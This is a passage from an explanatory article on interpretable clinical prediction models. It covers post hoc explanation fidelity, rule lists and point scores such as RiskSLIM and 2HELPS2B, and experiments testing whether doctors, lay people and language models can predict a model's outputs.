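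Another test is to change a fact that the reasoning relies on. If the model writes that it predicts an infection because the patient takes steroids, the researcher deletes the steroids from the record and asks again. If the answer stays the same, this suggests that the stated reason was not necessary, although the model may have had other sufficient reasons, as with the patient who has all three risk factors. A third test is to shorten or alter the reasoning and let the model finish. If the model gives the same diagnosis without most of the text, it probably did not need that text. But the text might still accurately describe how the model reached its answer by other means.

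A clinician who reads a medically sound argument has little reason to doubt that it describes the model, so fluent reasoning makes these tests more necessary. Sanchez and Yu warn that interpretation methods can persuade people with plausible rationalizations. They recommend mixing in false explanations as controls and having experts review them all without knowing which are genuine. In a study they cite of a heart muscle disease, biologists assessed a model's top-ranked gene interactions this way, alongside middle-ranked and random ones. Such a review guards against experts who approve whatever they see, but it cannot replace the tests of fidelity because it still measures agreement with medical knowledge.

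### Whether a post hoc explanation can be fully faithful

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful. If it matched everything the model computes, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who does not know which cases are wrong cannot trust the explanation or the model. The developers also have two models to debug instead of one.

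The steroid rule illustrates the danger, since it agreed with the infection model for 91.8% of patients but missed most of those at high risk. The improved rule, which adds older patients with diabetes, supports Rudin in another way, because it reproduces every flag and a hospital that needed only the flags could use it instead of the model.

However, the argument assumes that an explanation must stand in for the whole model. A statement about one aspect of a model can be exactly true. For example, "Steroids raise the predicted risk for every patient" is true of the infection model, but nobody could calculate a risk from it. Rudin's own proposal allows such statements. She suggests calling approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, so that users do not mistake them for descriptions of how the model calculates its predictions.

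An approximation can also be useful for auditing if the auditor knows the size of its error. Suppose a surrogate's predicted risk is within 2 percentage points of the black box's for every patient. If the surrogate gives two patients risks that differ by 20 points, an auditor can conclude that the black box's risks for them differ by 16 to 24 points, because each prediction can be off by up to 2. An average error of 2 points would not justify this conclusion, since the error for these two patients could be much larger. Proving a limit that holds for every possible patient is difficult for a neural network with many features, so auditors often know only the errors on the patients they have tested.

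An auditor with access to the black box can run both it and the surrogate on the patient in question. This shows whether their outputs agree in that case, which answers part of Rudin's objection about not knowing where the errors are, but it doesn't show whether they agree for the same reasons. However, auditors often look for faults, and a single confirmed fault is enough, so the surrogate only has to suggest where to look. If it suggests that the black box relies on race, the auditor can change the recorded race, leave everything else alone and run the black box again. Detecting reliance on other features that stand in for race would require further tests.

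Others object to Rudin's conclusion that hospitals should avoid black boxes for important decisions. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Post hoc tools would then be the only way to explain its predictions. This argument applies only where the opaque model predicts better, which Rudin doubts for most data with meaningful features.

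*No silver bullet* argues that even interpretable models need computed explanations. For example, a decision tree might check first for diabetes and then for steroid use, but flag everyone who takes steroids, whether or not they have diabetes. For a patient with both, the path through the tree is "diabetes, steroids, flag". Someone reading this path as the explanation would think diabetes had contributed, although the patient would have been flagged without it. In a large tree, a path can contain many such redundant conditions, and people cannot reliably find them by inspection. A program can remove them efficiently and return a shorter explanation that is still exactly true of the tree.

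## Simulatability: models a clinician can work through in the head

A simulatable model needs no separate explanation, because a clinician can work through it and arrive at the same output as the computer. Ustun and Rudin (2016) point out in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that its users can see how the prediction would respond to changes in several inputs, and that they know what they are overruling if they reject it. Experiments are needed to test whether clinicians work through such models reliably, but a model has to be small for them to try.

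### The size of a model and the length of one calculation

Lipton's definition requires that a person be able to finish the calculation in a reasonable time. People may disagree about what is reasonable, but he expects the limits of human mental capacity to keep their estimates within a few orders of magnitude of each other. For example, one surgeon might be willing to do five additions and another twenty, but neither would attempt a million.

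A clinician can check one patient's prediction from a large model if the calculation behind it is short. A decision tree with a million end points, for example, may require answers to only about 20 yes-or-no questions. But answering them does not show how the tree will treat the next patient, so a hospital that wants to review a model before adopting it needs the whole model to be small.

Whether a clinician can work through a model in the head depends on its size as well as its type. A logistic regression on 500 laboratory values has 501 parameters, while a neural network with three features and two intermediate values has only 11. Lipton concludes that large linear models, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

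Few people can work through even the infection model, with its four numbers, entirely in their heads. Adding up the log odds is easy, but turning −1.2 into a risk of 23.1% requires an exponential. A rule list requires no arithmetic, and a point score replaces the exponential with a printed table.

### A rule list for stroke risk

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often estimate the risk with a score called CHADS₂, which gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents an alternative, a list of rules built from the insurance records of 12,586 US patients, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The user reads down the list and stops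 at the first rule that fits the patient.

| Line | Condition | Stroke risk within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder (indicates an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| 3 | Mini-stroke | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| 4 | Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
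| 5 | Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| 6 | Aged 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

For example, a 66-year-old woman who is paralysed on one side and has also had a mini-stroke matches line 1, so her estimated risk is 58.9%. The mini-stroke does not affect this estimate.

A man of 74 has high blood pressure and diabetes but none of the conditions in the first five lines. He is too old for line 6, so he reaches the end of the list with a risk of 8.7%. At 69 his risk would have been 4.6%. His blood pressure and diabetes make no difference here, although they would have given him 2 points on CHADS₂.

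The list works only when read from the top, because each risk applies only to patients who match no earlier line. Line 6 gives a 4.6% risk for patients aged 70 or under, but a 65-year-old who has had a mini-stroke stops at line 3, with a risk of 23.8%. Likewise, line 4 gives the risk for patients with carotid disease only if they have no record of an earlier stroke or mini-stroke.

### How a program learns such a list

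Letham and colleagues started with 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, plus age and sex. A program searched the records for single entries and pairs of entries with a frequency of at least 10%. This left about 2,200 candidate conditions. The remaining task was to decide which to use and in what order.

For any given list, estimating the risks is simple. The program counts the patients who stop at each line and calculates

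risk = (strokes + 1) / (patients + 2)

If 100 patients stop at a line and 23 of them had a stroke, the estimate is (23 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 23.5%. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps the estimate away from 0% and 100% when few patients stop there.

To compare lists, the program uses Bayes' rule:

probability of the list given the data ∝ probability of the data given the list × prior probability of the list

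The prior probability is higher for short lists. Letham and colleagues set it to expect about three conditions per list and about one entry per condition. Judged on length alone, before any data are used, a list with three conditions is then more than four times as probable as one with six. They trained the model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the patients each time for testing, and every resulting list had seven lines. The extra lines must therefore have fitted the records well enough to outweigh the prior.

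There are about 10²⁰ ways to choose and order six conditions from 2,200, too many to try. The program starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes to add, remove or move one condition. It tends to accept changes that make the list more probable, but sometimes accepts changes that make it less probable, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre list. After 50,000 or more of these steps, it returns the most probable list it has sampled whose length and complexity are typical of the sample.

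Standard decision-tree programs work faster because they choose the best first question, then the best second question, without revising earlier choices. A poor first choice can make the rest of the tree less accurate. On the stroke data, two such programs each had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.756 for the rule list and 0.721 for CHADS₂.

### A bedside score for infection

The infection model has only three features, so a developer can turn it into a score by hand. Dividing each weight by 0.5, the smallest of them, gives 1 for each age band, 4 for steroids and 1.6 for diabetes. Rounding 1.6 to 2 gives a score with 1 point per age band, 4 for steroids and 2 for diabetes:

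log odds of infection = −3 + 0.5 × points

The clinician adds up the points and reads the risk from a table.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4.7% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 18.2% | 26.9% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 62.2% | 73.1% |

A patient in the oldest age band who has diabetes and takes no steroids gets 2 + 2 = 4 points, for a risk of 26.9%. The full model gives 23.1%. The estimates differ because 2 points for diabetes add 1.0 to the log odds, whereas its weight in the full model is 0.8.

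The score therefore overestimates the risk of every patient with diabetes and is exact for everyone else. If the full model is right, 170 of every 1,000 patients with diabetes will develop an infection, but the score predicts 199. Lowering the constant would correct that total, but the score would then underestimate the risk of everyone without diabetes.

Whether the error matters depends on the cut-off the hospital uses to flag patients. If it flags patients with a risk of at least 20%, the score and the full model flag the same people. With a cut-off of 25%, the full model flags only the 2% of patients who take steroids. The score also flags patients with diabetes in the oldest age band, so it flags about 10% of all patients, five times as many.

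A finer scale would remove the rounding error. If each point were worth 0.1, with 5 points per age band, 20 for steroids and 8 for diabetes, the score would match the full model exactly. But rounding keeps the numbers small and the score easy to use. On the finer scale, clinicians would have to add numbers as large as 20 and use a longer table.

### Optimizing the points directly

Developers usually build a score by fitting a logistic regression and then rounding its weights. Ustun and Rudin tested how this rounding affects the predictions. Their main measure was calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed risk at each point total, averaged over all patients. The infection score has a calibration error of only 0.7 percentage points, even though it overestimates the risk of patients with diabetes by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The overall error is low because most patients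 do not have diabetes.

Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number removes any feature whose weight is below 0.5. To prevent this, some developers first multiply all the weights so that the largest becomes 5. This keeps patients in almost the same order of risk but can distort the predicted risks if the developer does not undo the multiplication when converting points to risk. In the infection model, steroids have the largest weight, 2.0, so the multiplier would be 2.5. Multiplying the whole formula by 2.5 would change log odds of −1.2 to −3, and a risk of 23.1% to 4.7%.

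Ustun and Rudin's alternative, RiskSLIM, searches for the best whole-number points from the start. It minimizes

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀k

Here n is the number of patients and sᵢ is the constant plus patient i's points. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the event and −1 otherwise, so the first term is large when patients without the event have high scores or patients with it have low scores. The second term penalizes the number of features used, k, with a weight C₀ that the developer chooses. The developer can also impose limits, such as a maximum of five features or a rule that an earlier seizure may not lower the predicted risk of another.

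With 14 features and points from −5 to 5, there are about 380 trillion combinations even if the constant is fixed, which is too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM divides the combinations into groups and calculates a limit on how good the best score in each group could be. If that limit is worse than the best score found so far, the program discards the whole group. It can calculate these limits quickly because the first term of the formula is bowl-shaped, and a flat surface that touches a bowl from below never rises above it.

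When no remaining group could contain a better score, the program has proved that its score is the best one allowed. If it runs out of time first, it reports how far from the best the score could still be. A score produced by rounding may perform poorly because of the rounding, but if a score proved to be the best allowed performs poorly, the developer's limits were too strict for the data or the features carry too little information.

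One of the six test datasets was medical and covered 961 mammogram records. With at most five features, the three methods produced these results on records not used for fitting:

| Method | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 10.5% | 0.832 |
| Multiplying, then rounding | 16.2% | 0.846 |
| RiskSLIM | 5.0% | 0.843 |

The method with the best AUC had by far the worst calibration. A developer who checked only the AUC would have chosen it, and the table would have given clinicians very inaccurate risks.

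RiskSLIM is also coarse, because each point changes the log odds by exactly 1. The age weight of 0.5 in the infection model would have to become 0 or 1. A developer could avoid this by recoding age, for instance by giving 1 point to patients in the oldest band and none to the others.

### A seizure score in hospital use

Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital and used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a score for intensive care patients monitored by electroencephalography (EEG). Many seizures in these patients cause no visible convulsions. The data contained 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals and 87 features, and 12.5% of the recordings came from patients who had a seizure in the next 24 hours.

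The score has six items. Brief rhythmic discharges on the EEG add 2 points, and the other items add 1 point each: an earlier seizure, epileptiform discharges, any of three named patterns, fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern, and any pattern that repeats more than twice a second. The risk is below 5% for 0 points, then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for 1 to 5 points, and over 95% for 6 or more. These figures follow the formula log odds = −3 + points. For example, a patient with an earlier seizure and one of the three named patterns, repeating more than twice a second, scores 3 points, so the risk is 50%.

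In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh and colleagues (2020) tested the score on an independent group of patients and asked how long an EEG must run before doctors can calculate it. They found that one hour without epileptiform findings was adequate screening for patients without earlier clinical seizures. They recommend at least 24 hours of recording for patients who score 2 or more in the first hour.

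In January 2025, three hospital campuses in Texas added the score and the recommended monitoring time to their EEG reports. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 patients from the two months before the change with 101 low-scoring patients from the four months after it. The paper reports that monitoring became 22.5% shorter, which matches the fall from 28 hours in December to 21.7 hours in February. Averaged over all the patients in each period, monitoring fell by 16%, from 27.0 to 22.6 hours.

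No patient with a score of 2 or less had a recorded seizure during monitoring, and all 18 patients the researchers excluded from the later group because of seizures had scored above 2. However, the study was small and had no control group, and shorter monitoring gives doctors less chance of detecting a seizure.

Doctors also did not follow the score closely. They monitored patients with 0 points for an average of 16.4 hours, although the recommended time was one hour. Some of the longest recordings were of patients who had survived a cardiac arrest. The researchers suggest that doctors wanted the EEG to help judge these patients' chances of recovery, which the score does not estimate.

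Users who can add up the score may still disagree about what the result means. Valaparla and colleagues describe the score as predicting seizures over 24 hours in one place and over 72 hours in another. They also count 2 points as low risk, although the risk in the original table is 27%.

### The cost in predictive accuracy

Models this simple are usually somewhat less accurate than more complex ones. The table compares the two on the same patients, including a group with acute brain injury from *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*.

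| Outcome | Simple model | AUC | More complex model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Rule list with seven lines | 0.756 | Random forest | 0.774 |
| Seizure | 2HELPS2B, six items | 0.819 | Logistic regression, 26 features | 0.845 |
| Seizure after acute brain injury | 2HELPS2B, six items | 0.81 | All EEG and clinical factors | 0.84 |

For stroke, the difference means that the random forest would correctly rank 18 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients in which one had a stroke and the other did not. In the brain injury study, the difference was not statistically significant, but the intervals of 0.76–0.85 and 0.80–0.88 do not rule out a real loss.

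Letham and colleagues also found that averaging the predictions of all the lists their program had sampled raised the AUC from 0.756 for a single list to 0.775, level with the random forest. But nobody can work through thousands of lists, so the averaged model is not simulatable.

These figures may understate how much accuracy is lost by using a simple model. In the stroke data, every feature was yes-or-no, and even age was split at 50, 60, 70 and 80, so a complex model had no exact laboratory values or changes over time to use. The seizure comparison included no black-box model. Rudin, who argues that hospitals should prefer interpretable models, co-wrote both the stroke and RiskSLIM papers, and researchers tend to take more care over their own method than over those they compare it with.

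Poor fitting methods can exaggerate how much accuracy a simple model loses. Ustun and Rudin's medical partners asked for a seizure score with at most four features. The best four-feature logistic regression had an AUC of 0.742, about 0.10 below the 26-feature version. RiskSLIM produced a four-feature score with an AUC of 0.801, only 0.044 below that 26-feature version, even though it was limited to whole-number points and had to meet other constraints.

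A simple model can also predict poorly. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which adds three risk factors to CHADS₂, had an AUC of only 0.677 on the stroke data. In the study that calibrated it, patients with 7 points had an estimated stroke risk of 9.6%, while those with 8 points had a risk of only 6.7%. Letham and colleagues suspect that adding up the risk factors is a poor way to model stroke, although chance could also explain a reversal between two such high scores. A doctor who adds up the points correctly would still naturally assume that more points mean more risk.

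Claims that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes often concern models that nobody could work through in their head. The generalized additive model for pneumonia had 46 curves and ten heat maps. An expert can inspect each one, which Lipton calls decomposability, but no one at the bedside could read off and add 56 values. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That comparison also focused on generalized additive models.

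Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from many fields. They label additive models as decomposable and small decision trees as simulatable. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the form most clinical predictions take, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best. For numerical outcomes, additive models and a method that searches for short formulas did best. Methods that enforce a simple structure took considerably longer to train.

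The study compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it does not measure how much accuracy they lose compared with black boxes. Its datasets are also tidier than most clinical records. Billa and colleagues dropped any feature with more than 30% of its values missing, which would have removed heart rate from the pneumonia data. A developer who wants to know how much performance a simulatable model would lose in a particular hospital therefore has to fit one with a good method, fit a complex model to the same records, and compare their AUC and calibration.

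### Images, waveforms and free text

All these models start from a table in which each entry already has a medical meaning. Murdoch and colleagues observed in 2019 that complicated models generally predict better in settings such as image analysis. Models have changed a great deal since then, but image data are still an obstacle for simulatable ones. A chest X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million features, and no single pixel means anything medically. A model short enough to work through mentally could use only a few pixels, so it would ignore nearly the whole image.

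An EEG with 16 electrodes, each recording 200 values a second, produces 11.5 million numbers an hour. 2HELPS2B can be short because a trained neurologist first reduces these numbers to five yes-or-no findings. The clinician can simulate the addition but not the neurologist's reading of the trace, which requires most of the skill and provides most of the information. In the brain injury study, clinical factors alone had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.82 for the EEG findings.

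Free text looks more promising because single words carry meaning, but a list of rules for it soon becomes too long to work through. A clinician could easily check the notes for the word "pneumonia", but that rule would also match "no sign of pneumonia" and "mother died of pneumonia", and each exception requires another rule.

A hospital could combine the two approaches by training a neural network to detect the EEG findings and having clinicians add up the points. Clinicians could also compare each finding with the trace. The network would remain a black box, so only the last step of the prediction would be simulatable.

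## Tests of whether people can predict what a model will do

A short formula lets clinicians work out a prediction themselves, but they may still add up the points wrongly, misread a curve or never try. Researchers can test how well people understand the model by asking them to predict its output. They can run the same test on a black box that comes with a SHAP chart or a written explanation, since anyone who has understood a model from its explanation should be able to predict its output.

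### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined the two standard tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a participant receives a case and an explanation and has to state the model's output, even if that output is wrong. Suppose again that the hospital flags patients whose predicted risk of infection is at least 20%. A researcher might describe a patient in the oldest age band who has diabetes and takes no steroids, and ask whether the infection model flags them. The right answer is yes, because the predicted risk is 23.1%.

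In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the model's output and has to name a change to the case that would alter it. Moving this patient to the middle age band would do so, because it lowers the predicted risk to 15.4%. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses this version. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal change the case themselves and ask participants to predict the model's new output.

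The counterfactual test can expose gaps that the forward test misses. A doctor with a SHAP chart from either of the two drug models could pass a forward test on a patient who takes both drugs, but in a counterfactual test would have to guess how the model's output would change if the patient stopped one.

### Why the tests need a control group

People can often predict a model's output without understanding the model. In the infection example, a participant who always answered "not flagged" would be right for about 90% of patients. Surgeons might do even better by judging for themselves who is at high risk, because a good model will often flag the same patients.

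People can also do well on the counterfactual test by guessing, since many changes to the input don't affect the output. For a patient in the youngest age band who has no diabetes and takes no steroids, a researcher could make four different changes, by moving the patient to either of two other age bands, adding diabetes or adding steroids. Only adding steroids would make the model flag the patient, so someone who always repeated the original answer would be right three times out of four.

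To interpret a score, researchers need to know how well similar people do on the same cases without the explanation. If surgeons predicted the flag correctly for 92% of patients when they had a SHAP chart and 91% when they didn't, they would have learned almost nothing about the model from the chart.

Hase and Bansal compared each participant's answers before and after they saw explanations. In their forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but people may also improve because they are seeing the cases a second time. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would show how much of the gain came from practice.

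An explanation can also give away the answer. Anyone who adds up the bars on a SHAP chart gets the model's output, even without knowing what the features mean. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché, Jacovi and colleagues therefore give participants explanations while they learn about the model but not during the test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) keeps the explanation but withholds the model's answer. It also uses a task in which neither subject knowledge nor visual intuition helps, so participants can beat chance only by learning something about the model's rule. Clinical tests can't easily use such a task, because clinicians bring medical knowledge to every case.

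### Doctors reading the curves of an intensive care model

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors understood the curves of a generalized additive model. They trained the model on 14,681 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The 34 features were the means and standard deviations of 17 variables, such as respiratory rate and blood pH. The model had a curve for each feature and heat maps for 34 pairs of features.

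Keeping the model small enough to review made it slightly less accurate. Its AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.872 for an additive model with 714 features and 0.870 for the best neural network from an earlier study of the same task.

Twelve doctors from the anaesthesiology and intensive care department of University Hospital Münster took part. Four were specialists, four were residents and four had a scientific background. After watching a ten-minute video, each doctor reviewed four curves and four heat maps. The researchers chose half the graphs because they agreed with medical knowledge and half because they contradicted it.

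For each graph, the doctors first read the risk at a given value, such as a mean respiratory rate of 37.93 breaths per minute, and found a value that produced a given risk. They then judged whether three to five statements were correct, such as that 35 breaths per minute carried a lower risk than 30. They also rated how certain they were that they understood the graph and said whether they would keep it in the model.

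The doctors got 91% of the readings right. Most errors came from rounding or from reading a neighbouring step of the curve. They judged 83% of the statements correctly. Specialists scored 89%, doctors with a scientific background 82% and residents 78%. Guessing would give about 50%, so someone who knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 83%. The doctors' median certainty was nevertheless "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the graphs.

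The doctors had the most trouble reading values from the two curves for standard deviations, which measure how much a patient's oxygen saturation and heart rate varied. They did about equally well on the statements with curves and heat maps. They complained most often that heat maps showed only faint differences in risk and that some curves jumped up and down with small changes in the feature. The training program also divided features into so many steps that some steps were too narrow to see.

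The study had no control group, so the doctors may have used medical knowledge to answer some of the questions. They probably did not answer most of them that way, because they did about as well on graphs that contradicted medical knowledge as on graphs that agreed with it.

A more serious limitation is that every question concerned a single graph. The doctors did forward simulation of one term when they read a risk from a curve, but they never had to combine all 68 terms into a prediction for a patient. The results are therefore better evidence for what Lipton calls decomposability than for simulatability. Even reading one graph at a time can mislead when features overlap. The model had curves for the total Glasgow Coma Scale score and for its component scores, so a doctor would have to read these curves together to see how consciousness affected the prediction.

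The doctors also disagreed about which graphs to keep, with agreement of 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some kept many graphs and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. If a hospital let doctors remove suspicious terms, as Caruana and colleagues proposed for the pneumonia model, the resulting model could depend heavily on which doctors the hospital asked.

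### House prices with visible and hidden coefficients

The best-controlled experiments tested lay people on apartment prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to five groups of about 250. Four groups used a linear model with either two or eight features and either visible or hidden coefficients. The fifth had no model.

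The two-feature model was

price in dollars = −260,000 + 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For the ordinary apartments, the two models also gave the same predictions after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. Participants with a model first saw ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed the model's prediction, saw what it was, and estimated the actual price.

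People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than people who saw no coefficients and had only the ten examples to learn from. So publishing a model's formula can make the model harder to predict if the formula is too long for people to use.

The kind of calculation matters as well as the number of features. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to an online survey that asked people to work out the output of formulas or describe their behaviour. They combined correctness and confidence into a score out of 100 and fitted a model to predict it:

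score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5n − 3.4m − 4.5c

Here s is the total number of variables, constants and operations, n is the number of operations, m is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as powers and cosines, and c is the number of times one of these directly follows another. In this model, adding a weighted feature to a formula lowers the predicted score by 1.8 points, and adding a power lowers it by more than 4. The model predicts scores only roughly, but it supports giving clinicians a printed table instead of an exponential.

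Being able to predict the house-price model did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, the group that saw two coefficients gave estimates about as far from the model's predictions as the group with eight hidden coefficients did. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had adopted the model's predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people noticed a model's errors by inventing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment at about $1.5 million, far too high. People who saw the model's coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who did not. The researchers ran three more experiments to find out why.

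| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Less correction |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess the model's prediction | Less correction |
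| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No significant difference |

The researchers think the coefficients gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. This explanation fits the results when people were given a warning, and those of the third experiment, in which people studied each apartment before they saw the model. Another possible explanation was that guessing the model's prediction had fixed a high price in people's minds, but the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, where people did not have to guess.

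Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested one kind of model on one task, and they caution that results may differ in medicine or with experts. The finding about predicting the model probably holds for clinicians too, because adding two terms is easier than adding eight. The finding about errors is less certain to hold. Clinicians know far more about unusual patients than lay people do about unusual apartments, but they may also have less time to look.

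A similar error could occur with the infection model. Suppose a patient uses a mild steroid skin cream, and the hospital's record lists it only as steroid use. The model would add 2.0 to the log odds, as it does for steroid tablets. A surgeon busy adding up the points might be less likely to notice the cream than one who had read the notes first. Hospitals could ask surgeons to make their own estimate before they see the model's, but someone would have to test whether this helps.

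### Language models in place of human participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use software in place of the participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains a program to do the participants' task with a given explanation, then checks whether the program does well with the same explanations that help people. More recent work uses a general language model as the participant.

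*ConSim* tested whether language models, in place of people, could predict the outputs of programs that classify short texts, such as biographies by occupation and film reviews as positive or negative. Testing one language model in 24,560 different settings cost about $7. According to the paper, such simulators do not replace human studies but can indicate which ones would be worth the expense.

In September 2026, however, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues reported in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models can pass the test without using the explanation. A model asked to predict which occupation a classifier will assign to a biography can work out the true occupation from the biography itself. The researchers had made this strategy less effective by choosing test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, which means that always giving the true label would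 score 50%.

Even so, on several datasets the language models scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or any examples of the classifier's behaviour. To reach 70%, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, perhaps because the same texts mislead both. Explanations usually added little to these scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". The average score was 71.2% with both methods.

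Hiding the names of the categories creates a different problem. If the labels are "Class 0" and "Class 1", a language model can't answer by naming the occupation unless the explanation reveals that Class 0 means surgeon. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that revealed only what the labels meant, and it beat every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

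In a medical test, a language model asked to predict a pneumonia classifier's output from a patient's notes could likewise diagnose the patient itself and ignore the explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases in which the classifier is wrong, choosing tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve, and including an explanation that only leaks the labels as a comparison. Their simulators were fairly small and did not reason step by step. Larger ones may make better use of explanations, but may also be better at solving the task without them.

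### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests whether a language model's explanation of one answer lets people infer its answers to related questions. The main measure, precision, is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers. It excludes questions for which the explanation implies no answer, so a vague explanation could get a high precision from very few questions.

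Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a comparison without explanations. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no general-knowledge question, the answer from the language model GPT-4, and a follow-up question that changed the original in some way. Participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

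With the explanations, people's accuracy at predicting the model rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance in a study of this size, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A clinician who became similarly confident after reading a language model's explanation of a diagnosis might check its next diagnosis less carefully.

Results varied with the type of follow-up question. When the follow-up added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% without the explanation to 82% with it. When it reversed an assumption of the original question, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. They did not help when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. A persuasive but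 irrelevant detail sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. With explanations, the weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. Some of this difference may arise because the language models could decline to guess, and the explanations may have led them to answer more often. On questions that people had also answered, a language model gave the same answer as the person only about 60% of the time. A developer who relied on language models alone would probably have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

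### What remains unknown about clinicians

Simulation tests with clinicians appear to be rare, and recent clinical studies tend to measure other things. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), for example, studied how an AI tool affected the performance and perceptions of 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. Such studies can show whether a tool is useful, but clinicians may perform better by following good advice even if they can't predict what the tool will advise for the next patient.

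The Münster study shows that doctors can read most single curves correctly. It does not show whether they can calculate a patient's total risk from a complete model, whether a SHAP chart or a heatmap would help them predict a black-box model's output, or whether what they learn lasts beyond the day of the test. In the house-price experiments, lay people who could predict the model were no better at noticing its mistakes, and it is not known whether the same is true of clinicians.

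A hospital could test this by randomly giving some of its surgeons the points table for the infection score and others only past patients with the score's predictions. Both groups would then predict the score's output for new patients and say how it would change if, for example, a patient stopped taking steroids. The test should include patients for whom the score is clearly wrong, such as the one with the skin cream. A surgeon who understands the score would predict its high estimate for that patient, and the hospital could then ask whether the surgeon would act on it.

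## Relevance: what clinicians and patients need, and whether explanations improve decisions

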